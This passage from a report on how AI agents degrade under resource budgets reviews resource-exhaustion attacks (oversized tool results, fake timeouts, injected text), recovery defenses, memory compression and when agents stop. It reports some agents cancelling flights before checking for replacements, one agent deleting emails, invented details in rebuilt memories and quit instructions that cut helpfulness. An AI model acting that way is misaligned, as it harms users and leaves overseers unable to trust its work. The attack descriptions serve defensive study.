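A margin for busy weeks offers little protection against hostile tool results. In *Bounded Autonomy*, Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested attacks that inserted 128 KiB of text at a time. In ordinary English that is roughly 30,000 tokens, more than the airline's context limit. An operator needs a separate limit on the size of tool results, and the tests should include hostile results.

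Their defense, published in November 2026, divides each task into fixed subtasks and gives each a one-time token allowance. Trusted software checks whether a subtask is finished using the application's own data rather than the agent's report. The defense also reserves 10% of the total budget for recovery. If a subtask runs out of tokens or gets stuck, the software can restart it from verified information, up to three times per task, but it never refills the reserve.

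To set the allowances, Chen and colleagues recorded how many tokens ordinary subtasks needed. They counted the most each call could have used as well as what it did use, because the software must reserve the maximum before the call begins. If an agent has used 20,000 tokens and its next call could use up to 18,000, it needs an allowance of 38,000, even if the call then uses only 3,000. They aimed to cover 95% of tasks, then added 2% to the allowance. Their calibration rule needs at least 19 recorded tasks to reach 95%, and with exactly 19 it must base the allowance on the most demanding one.

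Without an attack, the defense had almost no overall effect on task success or token use. With a Qwen model, the agent solved 76% of the 127 test tasks whether or not it had the defense, and the defense raised token use by 0.2%. When the attack was a single tool result of 512 KiB, the undefended agent used 913,000 tokens per task on average, and the defense cut this by 77%.

But limiting tokens didn't keep the agent working. The next table gives the share of tasks the defended Qwen agent solved, averaged over four strengths of each attack.

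| Attack | With the recovery fund | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted text added to the context | 58% | 21% |
| One oversized tool result | 64% | 23% |
| Fake timeouts | 55% | 31% |

An attacker who could only make an agent use more resources can make it fail once it has a strict limit. The recovery fund undid much, but not all, of this damage. When the attack added unwanted text four times, the defended agent did worse than the undefended one, solving 43% of tasks compared with 57%. The attacks also followed a fixed script, but an attacker who knew about the three recovery attempts could try to use them up.

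### Three ways to soften a collapse

Earlier experiments suggest some remedies, such as lowering precision before dropping text, or catching bad tool calls and asking the agent to correct them. Three other remedies act on the budget more directly.

| Remedy | Where the threshold moves | Transition width | Severity of failures | Cost at full budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on varied budgets | Probably to smaller budgets | Unknown | Unknown | Extra training, with an unclear effect on success |
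| Reserving budget for a final answer | Possibly to smaller budgets | Unknown | May replace an unfinished run with a wrong answer | Probably small |
| Reducing memories and restoring them later | To smaller budgets | Unknown | Most of the loss is reversible | About 3% more processing time |

*Training on varied budgets* teaches an agent to plan around a limit. In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen models on AppWorld's simulated errands. Each training episode had a limit drawn at random from a fixed set, and the agent received the remaining budget after every turn. Before this training, the 9-billion-parameter model solved only 37% of tasks within 36 steps, even when the limit was stated.

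The best training rewards increased the share of tasks solved within the limit, including at limits not seen in training. The agents learned to fit more work into each step. With a limit of ten steps, they made about 1.9 app calls per step, while an agent trained only to succeed made about one. This lowers the number of steps a task needs, which should move the threshold, but it may not save any calls or tokens.

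Agents that got no reward for training episodes that exceeded the limit did well, averaging 3.3 percentage points below the best method at each budget. Agents whose training episodes were cut off at the limit averaged 7.6 points below, perhaps because they never saw what happened when they exceeded it. Agents penalized for exceeding the limit were the best at keeping to it, but they solved fewer tasks within it.

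At large budgets, the best rewards often gave similar results. All of those agents had received budget training, so this doesn't show that the training leaves performance at large budgets unharmed. Lamb and colleagues trained each agent on one kind of budget and used one training run for most comparisons. Their agents still sometimes exceeded their budgets, so enforcing a strict limit requires a cutoff. This training also can't help an agent plan around a cut it can't see, such as a smaller cache.

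*Reserving budget for a final answer* prevents an agent from using its whole budget on research. *Spend Less, Reason Better* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2026) applies this to a system that answers questions by exploring several lines of search. If the system has no answer when its tool calls run out or its tokens run low, it picks the most promising line and answers from the evidence found so far.

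The system also becomes more selective as its budget shrinks. It raises each line's score to the power 1/r, where r is the fraction left of its tokens or tool calls, whichever is scarcer. If two lines score 0.8 and 0.4, the better one has a 67% chance of selection at the start and 94% when a quarter of the scarcer resource remains.

With five tool calls and 2,000 tokens, the system got 33.8% of questions exactly right, compared with 19.4% for a method that ran separate attempts and took a vote. The voting method needed four times that budget to reach 33.4%. It counted only finished attempts, so part of the system's lead at the small budget may come from forcing an answer. The researchers tested the contributions of the search tree, the scoring and the growing selectivity at a middle budget, but they did not test the forced answer alone. The earlier result that a separate answer budget helped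 Qwen3-8B on math problems is more direct evidence for reserving part of the budget for the answer.

Forcing an answer has little downside at full budget, because the system uses the forced answer only if it has no answer yet. But it may not lower R_fail(B), since about two-thirds of the answers at the smallest budget were still wrong. A wrong guess does little harm in a quiz, but an agent that guesses the size of a refund may do more damage than one that runs out of budget. For such tasks, the agent could instead use the reserve to report what it has and hasn't done.

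When a budget shrinks, an agent can reduce its memories and restore them once the budget recovers. *CrystalMem* (Wu and Huang, 2026) stores each memory at one of four levels of detail. When space runs short, it lowers the level of the memories with the smallest penalty per byte saved. The penalty includes both the usefulness lost now and the computing needed to rebuild the memory later. The system deletes a memory only if that memory is already a bare trace and space is still short.

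When space becomes available again, a language model rewrites the reduced memories using what remains of them and related memories. The system accepts a new version only if it contains the key facts recorded when the memory was first reduced.

Wu and Huang cut the memory budget in stages to 25%, then raised it back to 100%. At 25%, CrystalMem retained 84% of its original performance. The best of the systems that either kept or deleted each memory retained 79%, and one that deleted the least recently used memories retained 59%. When the full budget was restored, CrystalMem recovered to 98%, while four other systems reached 71–89%.

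They also prove that a system with no trace of a deleted memory must, on average, lose at least the memory's value multiplied by the chance that the information won't reappear. If a memory is worth 2 points of performance and has a 30% chance of reappearing, deleting it lowers performance by at least 1.4 points on average. Choosing more carefully which memories to delete reduces this loss but can't eliminate it unless the deleted information was worthless or certain to reappear.

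When the language model rebuilds a memory, it can't recover a detail that no longer exists in the trace or in related memories, but it can invent a plausible one. The check rejected 27.5% of the versions rebuilt from bare traces, and removing it lowered performance by 2.8 points. A false detail could still pass if it didn't conflict with the recorded facts. Wu and Huang report average performance, so their results don't show how often a rebuilt memory leads to a severe error.

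With a constant budget, performance was almost the same at 60% of the full memory as at 100%, and only slightly lower at 40%. The threshold is therefore probably below 40%, but nearly flat performance followed by losses at 25% isn't evidence of a more gradual decline. Managing the levels added 3.4% to processing time, and rebuilding used 7.3% more tokens as the budget recovered.

### When stopping is safer

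An agent that declines gradually keeps doing some useful work, but it can also do more harm than one that collapses. If the rate of severe errors rises from 1% to 3% in a week with 50,000 episodes, the agent makes 1,000 extra severe errors, and the operator may not notice. If every episode stops with an error message, someone will probably notice within minutes.

Whether an agent should continue depends on the cost of an unnoticed error. Let v be the value of a correctly finished task, H the harm from an error, h the cost of stopping and p the chance of an error. Continuing is better on average when:

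p < (v + h) ÷ (v + H)

Suppose a finished refund is worth $5, passing the customer to a human costs $10, and a wrong refund costs $300. The agent should stop once the chance of an error exceeds 15/305, or about 5%. If a wrong refund costs only $20, the agent should continue until the chance reaches 60%. At $300 per wrong refund, the gradually declining agent G shouldn't handle refunds at 80% of its cache, where it fails 12% of the time, while S could continue down to 40% of its cache.

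Stopping is safe only if the agent does it early enough. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, the agent should carry out one version and decline or ask a question when the other has a flaw, such as conflicting evidence or a broken tool. An agent that always acts or always stops scores zero. The best model handled both versions correctly in 59.5% of pairs, and 13 of the 17 did so in fewer than half. Some agents canceled a customer's flight, found that no suitable replacement existed, and only then reported the problem.

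Explicit instructions about when to quit may help. In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) told 12 models to quit if they couldn't rule out harm or needed more information. Safety scores rose by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3, and helpfulness fell by only 0.03. Merely mentioning that quitting was possible raised safety by 0.17.

These averages combine very different results. GPT-4o's helpfulness fell from 1.16 to 0.85, and Llama 3.1 8B never quit. All 144 scenarios involved vague instructions and possible harm, so the experiment can't show how often the instructions about quitting would interrupt routine work. One language model simulated the tools and another graded the results. Neither this study nor *AgentAbstain* cut a budget, so both test whether agents can recognize a reason to stop, but not whether they recognize a shortage.

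Agents do not reliably predict when they will run short of budget. Lin and colleagues found that stopping a run when the model first called its task impossible would have caught 124 of GPT-5.2's 215 failed runs and 62 of Claude Opus 4.7's 169. Training raised a small model's accuracy at predicting failure in Sokoban from 25.5% to about 90%, but models trained to estimate budgets on one task did much worse on another.

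A fixed rule is probably safer for budgets that software can measure. Before an agent cancels a flight, the software could check that enough calls and tokens remain to book the replacement, confirm it and report the outcome. If too few remain, the agent should stop before cancelling and hand over its notes. The software also has to make this decision when the cache shrinks, because the agent can't tell that it has shrunk.

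### What official guidance recommends

In *Graceful degradation and configuration management*, Amazon's cloud company, AWS, advises operators of agents to monitor each stage of an agent's work, give important agents separate resources, and introduce changes gradually, with automatic reversal if they cause trouble. It also recommends setting an alarm for when the context is 80% full and automatically summarizing or deleting material before memory runs out.

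Some of this advice fits the experimental evidence well. Counting failed tool calls would have revealed the damage to the 4-bit Gemma model that did not show in its final score. Separating resources should also help keep agents from pushing each other's data out of a shared cache. Automatic reversal is less certain to help because it depends on a test that detects the problem, and for weeks Anthropic's tests missed the harm from its limit on answer length.

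The 80% alarm would have gone off before the PropWorld agent exceeded its input limit, because the agent's memory filled 95% of the space at the last checkpoint before the failure. It wouldn't have helped AwardWise's older design, which got fewer than half its replies right with just 25 flights in the table, far too few to fill the context. Ye and Tan also use 80% as an example of when to warn an agent about its budget. Both figures are rules of thumb, and an operator who has measured the agent's curve can replace them with a figure based on that agent's own threshold.

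The automatic response needs testing too, because summarizing the context also cuts the agent's budget. A summary may have caused Summer Yue's agent to start deleting emails, so an alarm that triggers a summary could cause the failure it was meant to prevent. In AWS's five-level maturity model, operators adjust alarms and responses based on observed outcomes only at the last level. An operator who runs the sweep before release can make these adjustments from the start, using simulated customers instead of real ones.
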